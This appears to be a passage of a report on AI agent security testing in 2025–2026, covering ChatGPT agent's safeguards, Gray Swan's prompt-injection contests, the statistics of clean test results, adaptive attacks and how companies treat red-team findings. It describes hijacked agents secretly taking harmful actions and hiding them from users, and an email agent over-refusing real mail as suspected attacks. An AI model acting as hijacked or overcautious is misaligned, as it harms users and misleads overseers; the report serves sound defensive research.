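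OpenAI also accepted that users might collect dangerous information in small pieces over many conversations. It considered the risk low because of an experiment with people who had no background in biology. They took two 60-minute quizzes on making biological weapons, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one subject, the average score was 51% with the agent and 45% without it. On the other, it was 37% with the agent and 38% without.

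The experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect, and it gives fairly good evidence that the agent had no such effect within an hour. It is weak evidence about information leaking over longer periods, because OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning.

### What OpenAI held back at launch

OpenAI also restricted what the agent could do, which made it less useful to customers. Some restrictions depended on the model working as intended, while others would still hold if a web page manipulated it.

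The agent was supposed to ask the user before doing anything with real consequences, such as making a purchase or sending an email. A user who gives it an afternoon of errands has to stay near the screen to approve these requests, and by the twentieth may approve without reading.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate. It asked before every payment and every change to document permissions, and before 99.9% of important messages. But OpenAI was testing for mistakes during ordinary tasks, and it had trained the model itself to decide when to ask. These results therefore don't show that a hijacked agent would ask too.

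OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. An agent that failed 30% of the time would pass all eight about 6% of the time.

On sensitive sites such as email or banking, a feature called Watch Mode stopped the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This gave users a chance to notice a hijacking, but they had to watch the agent work, and doing a short task themselves would often be quicker.

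The agent was also meant to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers. It refused high-stakes financial tasks in 89% of OpenAI's tests, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator. When it does refuse, users who want help paying bills lose a useful service.

Two other restrictions relied less on the model. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory, which normally carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next, so hidden instructions could not make the agent give those facts away. Users therefore had to repeat details such as a nut allergy or a preferred airport for each task. OpenAI also limited the terminal's network access to downloading images, certain datasets such as official government statistics, and related information. This gave a program running there much less opportunity to send stolen data to an attacker, but it also prevented the program from gathering prices from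 ordinary shops or sending its results to another service.

These restrictions are the more convincing applications of least privilege, but they left the most obvious route of attack open. The agent's browser could still read a stranger's web page and then open an account where the user had logged in, and the attacks on Comet's users had needed nothing more. OpenAI could not prevent this without giving up much of the product, so it relied on training, filters, confirmations and the user's attention.

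OpenAI presented several of these limits as temporary. In its launch announcement, the company said it expected to adjust the amount of oversight "to make it more useful while ensuring it's safe to use". According to Futurism's *Agent Grift*, the agent mode in OpenAI's later Atlas browser still could not read or write memories.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched a successor, ChatGPT Work (covered by PPC Land), and later withdrew ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser was at first much more restricted. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explained that it would not sign in to websites or complete payments, and that a task would stop if it needed either. This closed the route that the 2025 restrictions had left open, at least through the browser. It also annoyed people who had relied on the old agent, one of whom complained in the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent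 performance issues (Plus plan)* that the new product could open LinkedIn but not continue once the site asked for a login.

OpenAI restored sign-ins the following month. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that an additional model now checks each login request for signs of deception, and that the user's password goes straight to the browser, bypassing the model that does the task. A hijacked agent therefore can't leak the password, but it may still be able to read what is in the account once the user has signed in.

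## Attack competitions and what a clean test result proves, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI did not publish how many attacks its hired security firms tried on ChatGPT agent, so outsiders can't tell how much effort the successful ones took. Organisers of public competitions are more open. They offer prize money to anyone who can make an AI agent misbehave, and they count the failed attempts as well as the successes. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, ran two large competitions in 2025 and 2026. Both used models inside simulated applications rather than testing real products end to end, but they show how often attacks work when hundreds of people keep trying.

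### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and several of the developers contributed to the $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and something the agent must not do, such as showing a user another patient's medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Software judged the attacks first, and the institute's experts dealt with appeals.

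Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 succeeded. According to Gray Swan (2025), every model failed many times on every target behaviour. The top five participants tied at 924 distinct successes each, so speed decided their order. Since 924 is 44 behaviours times 21 models, each of them had probably made every model fail on every behaviour.

The attack success rate depends on whether successes are divided by chats or by user sessions. Gray Swan divided by chats and got rates from 1.47% for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, and about 3.5% overall. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the contest, divides by user sessions and gives an overall rate of 12.7%. The two overall figures are compatible if a typical session contained three or four chats. But a builder who saw 3.5% in one brochure and 12.7%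 in another could easily conclude that the first product was safer.

Counted by session, indirect prompt injection succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The builders of Bing Chat and Comet had also defended those products less well against indirect attacks than direct ones.

The most alarming figures come from a separate test after the contest, in which the researchers replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single query broke 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them for most models. These percentages count behaviours, not attempts. Because every query was an attack that had already worked on some model, they show how quickly an attacker with a good collection of attacks could break an agent. A beginner without one would need much longer.

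### The indirect injection contest

Gray Swan's second contest dealt only with instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The agents used office and shopping tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

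One scenario resembles the email assistant. A user asks for urgent messages, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing email. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

The success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues divided successful attacks by all chats, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their chats, so the overall rate of 3.2% of chats would be 12.8% of submissions.

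The concealment rule also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and roughly half of those attacks also passed the concealment test. A user who notices an attack may be able to limit the damage, but can't get back invoices the assistant has already sent to a stranger, so the 16% matters more for many builders.

Claude Opus 4.5 also looks less secure when one counts behaviours rather than attempts. It resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack for 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one for each of the 37. A builder choosing between the two would still be right to prefer Opus, though a determined attacker might succeed against it.

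For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so a 0.5% rate means around 60 successes. A small firm with time for 100 attempts might have found none and reported a clean result.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose that each attack on the email assistant has a 0.5% chance of success, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 0.995. All 100 fail with probability 0.995^100, which is about 61%, so the chance of at least one success is

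1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

The tester would therefore probably find nothing. An attacker who made 300 attempts on the same assistant would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance.

A builder usually knows its test results and wants to know the failure rate. Suppose 300 random tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The builder can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives this limit quickly. With the few hundred cases typical of Singapore's pilot, even a perfect score would not rule out a failure rate of 0.5%, which is too high for an application that answers thousands of questions a day.

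Rarer failures need far more tests. To have a probability C of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is p, a tester needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

independent tests, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 0.01% failure rate and 99.99% confidence, the formula gives about 92,000 prompts, and even 95% confidence takes about 30,000. The mistaken figure of 10,000 in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, from a guest essay by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, gives only 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

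Mohiuddin may have been thinking of the average. If one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure, testers who send 10,000 prompts will see one failure on average, but some will see two or three and 37% will see none. The correction strengthens his argument that brute-force testing is impractical. But a builder who relies on the published figure would put his chance of missing the failure at one in 10,000, when it is more than one in three.

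All of these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of what the product will face. That is roughly true for the hospital in Singapore, which could draw reports from its own files, but it is a poor approximation for attacks, because attackers don't pick their messages at random.

### Why attempts are not independent

Several tests have measured the effect of repeated attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US institute CAISI tried 25 times to hijack an agent into doing each of five harmful tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts from a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with up to 200. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for two newer models. The last column below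 shows what the one-attempt rate would predict if attempts were independent and all targets equally easy.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
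| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker every time, but less than the simple formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. If attacks on an assistant succeed one time in ten on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, the average failure rate is 0.5%, as in the earlier example. The formula then predicts a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task. The actual chance would be only about 5%, because the attacker would almost certainly succeed on a vulnerable task but never on the others.

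CAISI also found that an average can hide large differences in harm. Its five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous, and a builder would want to know that before the 57% average.

Learning has the opposite effect, because a person whose attack fails can change it, and the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. In the 2026 contest, successes against several models began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have discovered effective strategies and then reused them. The real chance could therefore be well above or below 39%.

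Reuse also makes the number of successes hard to interpret. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word still counted as new. One person submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on 21 behaviours and nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain many repeats of the same one, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

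The same problem affects clean results. Suppose a firm writes 30 attacks, words each one ten ways, and finds no failures in the 300 tests. If the versions of each attack succeed or fail together, the firm has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. Few builders would notice this from a report that mentioned only 300 tests and no failures, so they should ask how many different attacks the testers tried.

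### An email assistant that leaked nothing

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and a file of secrets, and invited readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to try to make it reveal the secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of instructions telling it to protect the file and not to act on commands in emails. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that about 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails in three days, and none got the secrets. By June, 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without causing a leak, according to Willison (2026).

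If these had been independent random tests, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.05%, which would be impressive for an assistant with such simple instructions. But the conditions unusually favoured the defence. By about the 500th email, the agent had recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping messages as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant that skipped real mail this way would be useless. An ordinary inbox might contain one hostile email among hundreds of harmless ones, which would give the agent much less reason to be suspicious.

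Most of the attempts were also single messages. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. He wanted the agent to answer everyone, because each reply helps an attacker plan the next message, but the experiment was already costing him money and had got his Google account suspended.

Willison took the result as a sign that the developers' training was working. He still would not recommend using such an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed.

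Results for the same model in other settings support his caution. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, and that single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a graphical interface. A builder who had seen only the coding result, or only Irarrázaval's, might have felt safe giving the model control of a browser.

### Why static test sets flatter a defence

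Developers have often had months to train a model against attacks like those in a public benchmark or other static test set, whereas a real attacker starts with attacks that still work.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and measuring their success on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so a builder who had relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the danger. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for.

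In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

Even recent attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, depending on which ones are chosen. After the 2026 contest, the organisers tested which successful attacks also worked on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Attacks collected from weak models may therefore be a very poor test of a strong one.

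The organisers publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, which outsiders can't download. This was responsible, since publishing attacks that worked on popular commercial models would have helped criminals. But a builder who runs these 95 attacks against an assistant based on one of those closed models should expect a nearly perfect score, because the organisers chose only attacks that had failed on those models.

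Competitions avoid some of this because the participants can respond to whatever the agent does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them particularly for models that already resist known attacks. But competitions are slow and need many willing people, so a builder can't hold one after every software update.

### Contest conditions and real products

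A fair objection to both contests is that no company would let a stranger attack its product like this. The average participant in 2026 made about 585 attempts, and a commercial service's monitoring system might have flagged the account long before that, as OpenAI's did when its own testers attacked ChatGPT agent. Finished products can also have filters and confirmation requests that the simulated ones lacked.

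This objection is stronger for jailbreaks than for hidden instructions. People trying to jailbreak a product have to use it, so the company can ban them. People attacking the email assistant's users can practise on their own accounts, as Zenity's researchers did with their calendar invitation for Comet, or on a similar model elsewhere. Safeguards help, but they have limits. In the graphical test of Opus 4.6, they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

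Participants in the 2026 contest also knew more than most attackers would. They could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action the agent had to take. A real scammer would have to guess what the user had asked and which tools the assistant had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

That is true of the information participants had, but it's misleading as a description of the success rates. The contest was open to beginners, and the rates include every careless first try. A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and their rates must have been well above the average. The attacker also couldn't follow up after the agent's response, as a scammer exchanging emails with an assistant could. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates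 as measures of security in real use.

Most of the models in that contest also ran with extended reasoning switched off, to make the comparison fairer to models without it. When the organisers replayed the successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. Products that use reasoning may resist attacks somewhat better than the models in the contest did, but this difference is small and was measured on one model.

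Another objection is that prizes attract more effort than an ordinary product would. This is probably true of a shop's chatbot, which few people have reason to attack 585 times. But the prizes were small for the amount of work. They averaged less than $3 per successful attack in the 2025 contest and less than $5 in the 2026 contest, although the organisers did not award the money per attack. Access to one person's email and bank account could be worth far more to a criminal. The prizes may be a better guide to the low cost of finding attacks than to the effort real attackers will make.

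### Newer models and the next contest

The best models have improved greatly since these contests. On the indirect injection benchmark that Schneier cites, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time in July 2026, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark. On the benchmark from the 2025 contest, 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded, and the success rate remained near zero after 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the test results.

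Other developers' models have not improved as much. GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, hardly better than GPT-5.5's 20.8%, and the two other versions of GPT-5.6 failed 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. The best model from outside Anthropic was Muse Spark, at 16.5%. Anthropic published this comparison in its report on Opus 5, so it had an interest in the result, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. A builder who hears that "newer models" resist prompt injection still needs to check which model the product uses.

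Scores on the 2025 benchmark also call for caution. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark's attacks private so that developers can't train their models to pass. But it gave the full contest data to the contest's sponsors, including Anthropic, so that they could test their next models. If a sponsor's later model scores very well, the score alone doesn't show whether the model resists attacks in general or did well partly because its developer learned from these ones.

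New contests give better evidence, because participants can invent attacks that no developer has seen. In October 2026, Gray Swan began a larger contest on indirect injection, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios each week until 2 November. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that models have become substantially more robust since the company's first competition in 2024, when clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day.

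Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, also told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top participant in the original competition was a lawyer from Melbourne. If there are fewer capable attackers as the models improve, a contest with few successful attacks will be harder to interpret, because the agents might be secure or the people who could have broken them might not have entered.

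## What builders expect and what organisations do with the findings, 2025 to 2026

Gray Swan counted every attempt in its contests, but there is much less evidence about what builders expect before a test. Many accounts of red teaming describe surprised builders. However, teams that expected roughly what their testers found have little reason to write about it, and firms that sell testing benefit from repeating the stories of those who were shocked.

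A good way to measure surprise would be to have builders write down their predictions and compare them with the testers' reports. Pamela Fox did something like this with her sample shop, and the small Llama model pleasantly surprised her.

### One team's surprise

Soo-Min Kim tells a more typical story in *We ran a red teaming test before launch*, a post on Product Hunt, where companies promote new products. Kim's team was about to launch an AI assistant and hired a red-teaming firm, referred to as "L" in the post. The team expected a few odd cases and some prompt injection attempts. L reported that the assistant could leak its system prompt and produce endless output, that some injection attacks got past moderation, and that an attacker could insert malicious content through email.

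The team had assumed that OpenAI's moderation service would catch most of what L found. But a moderation service is designed to detect things like hateful or violent text, and a polite request for the system prompt is neither, so the service could have missed much of it while working as designed.

Kim was also surprised that many of the flaws came from the underlying model and not from the team's code. L, which sells a tool for adding safeguards around a model, advised the team to add them. Kim thought L had done a good job of finding the problems but wondered whether its advice was "a convenient upsell". The team also doubted that it could build a better filter than OpenAI's, and had not decided what to do.

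This is an anecdote and may be partly promotional. Kim doesn't name the testing firm, give any numbers or report any repairs. Still, the findings are believable, since Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated attacks through email in 2023. If the account is accurate, the team was surprised by something that had been public for some time.

### What developers thought would protect them

Interviews provide better evidence, although the two most useful studies also did not record builders' predictions before a test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 people in China who build AI agents alone or in small teams. Only one raised prompt injection without being asked. Eight recognised that someone might attack their agent with crafted prompts. One of them had seen a user's comment take over a "digital human" and make it meow like a cat.

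These developers worried more about false answers and unsafe content, such as a children's app explaining how to make a bomb. That worry is reasonable, and the companies in Singapore's pilot had similar priorities. But 13 of the 28 developers admitted sending users' data to outside services or storing it without encryption. Nine put off security work until their product grew or faced a definite threat, and ten assigned some of the responsibility for security to platforms, model providers or users.

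The developers were volunteers, and only one had a background in security or privacy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that volunteers are more engaged than the average independent developer, in which case awareness may be even lower among those who didn't volunteer. The study excluded people building agents for companies, so it provides little evidence of what a bank would expect.

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM tested two proprietary agents in 2025 and then asked the development teams what protection they had relied on (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). One agent diagnosed bugs reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and proposed fixes. It started work when a developer tagged a bug report, and its team argued that anyone who did this was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

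The testers showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a bug report where the agent would read them but a person would not. The developer who tagged the report would then have consented to instructions they could not see. The team had also restricted the agent to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands had little-known features that could run other commands.

Third, the team assumed that the company's cloud systems were secure enough because they had already hosted other applications. Those systems had monitoring for unusual behaviour, but it did not flag the hijacked agent's actions because a hijacked agent acts from inside, as a trusted service.

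The other product let customers build their own agents. It had few restrictions because its developers expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent for real work. Many of the independent developers in China expected the platform to handle security. If one of them had built an agent on a platform like this, they and the platform's developers would each have expected the other to handle security.

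The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in June 2026 that companies developing models should assess general risks and keep working on defences against prompt injection, while companies deploying agents should isolate them, limit their access and monitor them. This is sensible, but it depends on the deploying companies knowing which tasks are theirs, and Kim's team evidently did not know.

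Surveys give mixed evidence on whether builders are complacent. Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026) puts confidence among organisations deploying agents "in the mid-70s" for testing, security and several other areas, and warns that most lack the controls to justify it. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), only 4% of organisations gave their security confidence the highest rating. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, from the penetration-testing company Cobalt, reports that the share of security professionals who felt able to keep up with AI's security implications fell from 64% to 51% in a year.

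All three companies sell products or services in this area, and they asked different questions. Respondents could also be fairly confident without choosing the top of the scale. The interviews suggest a more specific reason for builders' surprise: they often know there is a risk but are wrong about which part of the product will stop it. Kim's team trusted a content filter, and the GitHub assistant's developers a user's click. A clean result from too few tests can strengthen that trust.

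### Letting the defenders win

Even a builder who expects bad news may be unable to act on it shortly before launch. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. They included in-house testers, engineers who tested alongside their main job, employees of outside firms, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

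Eleven people described red teaming that started after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a missed launch date. One tester from an outside firm said that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss had hinted that the testers should let the blue team (the defenders) win, which would avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on".

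Another outside tester and his team made a weather prediction system produce false disaster reports with entertaining details. The managers at first thought these might be good publicity. The team also got into the system's back end and paused the sensors connected to it. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw, which was in the architecture. The managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

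A manager might have a good reason to stop people from interfering with sensors once they had proved their point. But the tester understood that the managers wanted the defenders to win, and stopping the attack did not repair the flaw.

A tester of an app for virtually trying on clothes and makeup also described pressure, because early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. These testers had some leverage, since the company could not release the app through Apple until it met the requirements.

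Most red teams have no such ally, and their members often have little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who would probably struggle to persuade a director to postpone a launch.

The work can also be distressing, and most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One of the two women in the study said her company had gradually moved women into reviewing AI-generated pornography after men complained or left, because managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company. But distressing work can harm the testers who stay, and if it drives others away, the company loses people who know where its product is weak.

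### What testers don't look for

Managers also influence what testers examine. One participant and the rest of his four-person team divided up a list of banned keywords and checked a social media platform's comment-writing bot against it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 terms. Testing against a keyword list can find forbidden words but will miss harmful advice given in ordinary language.

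An engineer at an online shopping company explained why it did so little. She said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant with AI safety rules in its industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

In-house testers may also know the product too well. One researcher said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults where the developers have already prepared defences. At another organisation, a manager told testers to skip public attacks because the engineers would already have dealt with them. That assumption is risky, as Brave's first attack on Comet closely resembled what Perplexity's own auditors had shown the company three months earlier.

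Few of the testers consulted research on the people who would use the product. When Ren and colleagues asked the testers whom they were protecting, their answers included teenagers, people who are easily misled, and the customers of one shop. Most participants were in their twenties and had to guess how a frightened or elderly person would react.

Some harms also take longer to appear than a test lasts. One tester's team surveyed users and found that older people who received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A tester might record a false storm warning as a minor inaccuracy, but the serious harm could come months later, when someone who received it ignores a real warning.

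Experts can't always fill this gap. A company developing a therapy chatbot invited psychologists to guide its work. The standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and the length made some people anxious. The company shortened the questionnaires and arranged for counsellors to help users who showed signs of distress during testing. This suggests that builders can find some of these harms before release by letting a few intended users try the product with help available.

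Ren and colleagues argue that subtle risks to vulnerable users often go unnoticed until after release. This is plausible given how the participants worked, but the study did not follow any product after its launch. The study is also small, and the researchers found some participants through other participants. Five participants were university researchers, and the most striking stories each come from one tester, without the manager's account. Some details, such as the government keyword lists, may be specific to China. The study therefore shows how these pressures can weaken a test, but it does not measure how many companies give in to them.

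### Is red teaming a formality?

Some critics think this kind of testing is mostly for show. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) repeats a 2024 argument by Feffer and others that red teaming can become "security theater" because the practice is so adjustable. A company can choose the threats, the testers and the definition of success. A company that spends three months attacking its product and one that spends an afternoon searching for banned words can both truthfully say they have red teamed their products.

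Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that organisations need to track each problem, decide how urgent it is, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused new ones. Without this, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise".

They also think most companies start too late. Red teaming grew out of military war games, where its purpose was to challenge a plan before anyone acted on it. They want red teamers to ask at the outset whether a product needs AI at all and what it must never do. At that stage, someone could question whether an assistant that summarises email needs a tool for sending it. The tool is easier to remove while the product is still a diagram than after the company has advertised it to customers.

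Majumdar and colleagues propose continuing the questioning through seven stages, ending with the product's retirement. Few small builders could afford this, and the proposal uses "red teaming" to mean most of what others call risk management. Early questions also can't replace attacks on a finished product. A review of the plans could easily have missed the configuration faults that the UK AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's product.

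Some practitioners share the critics' concern about what happens after a test. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of attacks for testing models. One, a doctoral student, said, "We really care about fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming," and complained that many attack methods capture only narrow behaviours. But the interviewees' concern is weak evidence of what companies do, because 15 of the 22 were doctoral students and only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited agreed to take part.

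An in-house tester in Ren's study said he researched threats, simulated attacks and sent the relevant departments a report with suggested improvements, and that he found the work meaningful. The repairs companies made after testing are stronger evidence of its value. For example, OpenAI patched the UK institute's jailbreaks, and Microsoft isolated FFmpeg. Those tests made the products safer, even if the companies also wanted good publicity.

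The share of flaws that builders fix would therefore be a good measure of whether red teaming is a formality. Cobalt reported in April 2026 that its clients had fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws its testers found in LLM applications, the lowest rate for any type of application. A typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk flaws overall. Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* put the previous year's figure for serious LLM flaws at 21%, so builders may be improving, although the two reports may define the flaws differently.

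Builders can have a low repair rate without ignoring their testers. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, says many of the flaws are in the models, which clients often can't fix directly. Kim's team had the same problem. Clients have also probably had less time to repair LLM flaws, since Cobalt began testing these applications only in 2022. But a builder who can't repair a model can still restrict the data it can reach, as Ollman recommends.

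Cobalt surveyed 450 security professionals about repairs in general. Among top executives, 57% believed that their organisation consistently fixed flaws by the agreed deadlines, compared with only 15% of the security staff who do the work. Cobalt sells testing and benefits from such findings, but the gap is very large. An executive who is wrong about this could approve a launch believing that someone has fixed the flaws the testers reported.

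### How common is outside testing?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT agent and Comet, using only public information and correspondence with the companies. It found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the agents and no published results from internal safety tests for 25. It found documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

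These figures measure what companies disclose about testing, not how much testing they do. Staufer and colleagues record "None found" when they find no information, and "None" only when they can confirm that something is absent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of a possible 30 responses contained substantive comments.

The Index lists no third-party testing for Comet because it covers the position at the end of 2025, before Trail of Bits published its audit. The Index may also miss some information that was already public. ChatGPT agent is not among the three products it lists with documented outside testing, even though OpenAI's system card names several outside testers.

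Even when a company mentions a test, customers may learn very little about it. HubSpot, which sells business software, reports that PacketLabs did a penetration test of its agents but doesn't publish the method or results. Companies are more open about what their products can do. Nine of the 30 agents have published scores on capability benchmarks, often without any safety results.

A company that pays for an outside test and does well has an obvious reason to announce it, so the lack of announcements for 23 products is some evidence that outside testing is uncommon. This evidence is weak because a company may have promised confidentiality or may dislike the results. The Index also covers only prominent, general-purpose agents, and smaller companies may behave differently.

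Surveys give very different figures for how common adversarial testing is. Alsop (2025), in *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*, reports that 33% of developers and quality-assurance professionals use red teaming. The figure comes from a survey by Applause, which sells testing services. Its more than 4,400 respondents included consumers, and Alsop doesn't report how many were professionals. The following month, Cobalt reported that 95% of firms had carried out penetration tests on their generative AI applications.

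Both figures could be accurate, because Applause asked developers and quality-assurance staff about red teaming, while Cobalt asked security leaders about penetration testing, which can miss hidden instructions. Neither figure shows how many companies brought in outsiders.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which had no testing company behind it, examined 157 open-source agent projects. It found that quality assurance was common but covered the agents' workflows unevenly. This finding fits the interviews better than either survey does, since most of the builders interviewed had taken some precautions but left important parts of their products unprotected.

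### What confidentiality costs

Publishing test reports could help attackers, and builders also have a commercial reason to keep them private. A company that admits to serious flaws may look worse than a competitor that never checked. In Ren's study, university researchers told regulators what they had found, while companies generally preferred not to attract attention.

But when findings stay secret, builders have to rediscover the same flaws. If L was right that many of the problems in Kim's assistant came from the underlying model, other products built on that model probably had them too. When someone finds a flaw in an ordinary component such as FFmpeg, a public notice can identify the faulty version, and everyone who uses it can update. Kim's post doesn't name the model, so other builders can't tell from it whether their own products might have the same problems.

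The delay in publishing the Comet audit had a similar drawback. In the ten months between the tests and the published account, other companies released browsers with comparable assistants, including OpenAI's Atlas and Opera's Neon. Their builders could learn from public reports about Comet only because Brave, a competitor, had found the flaws independently and chosen to publish them.

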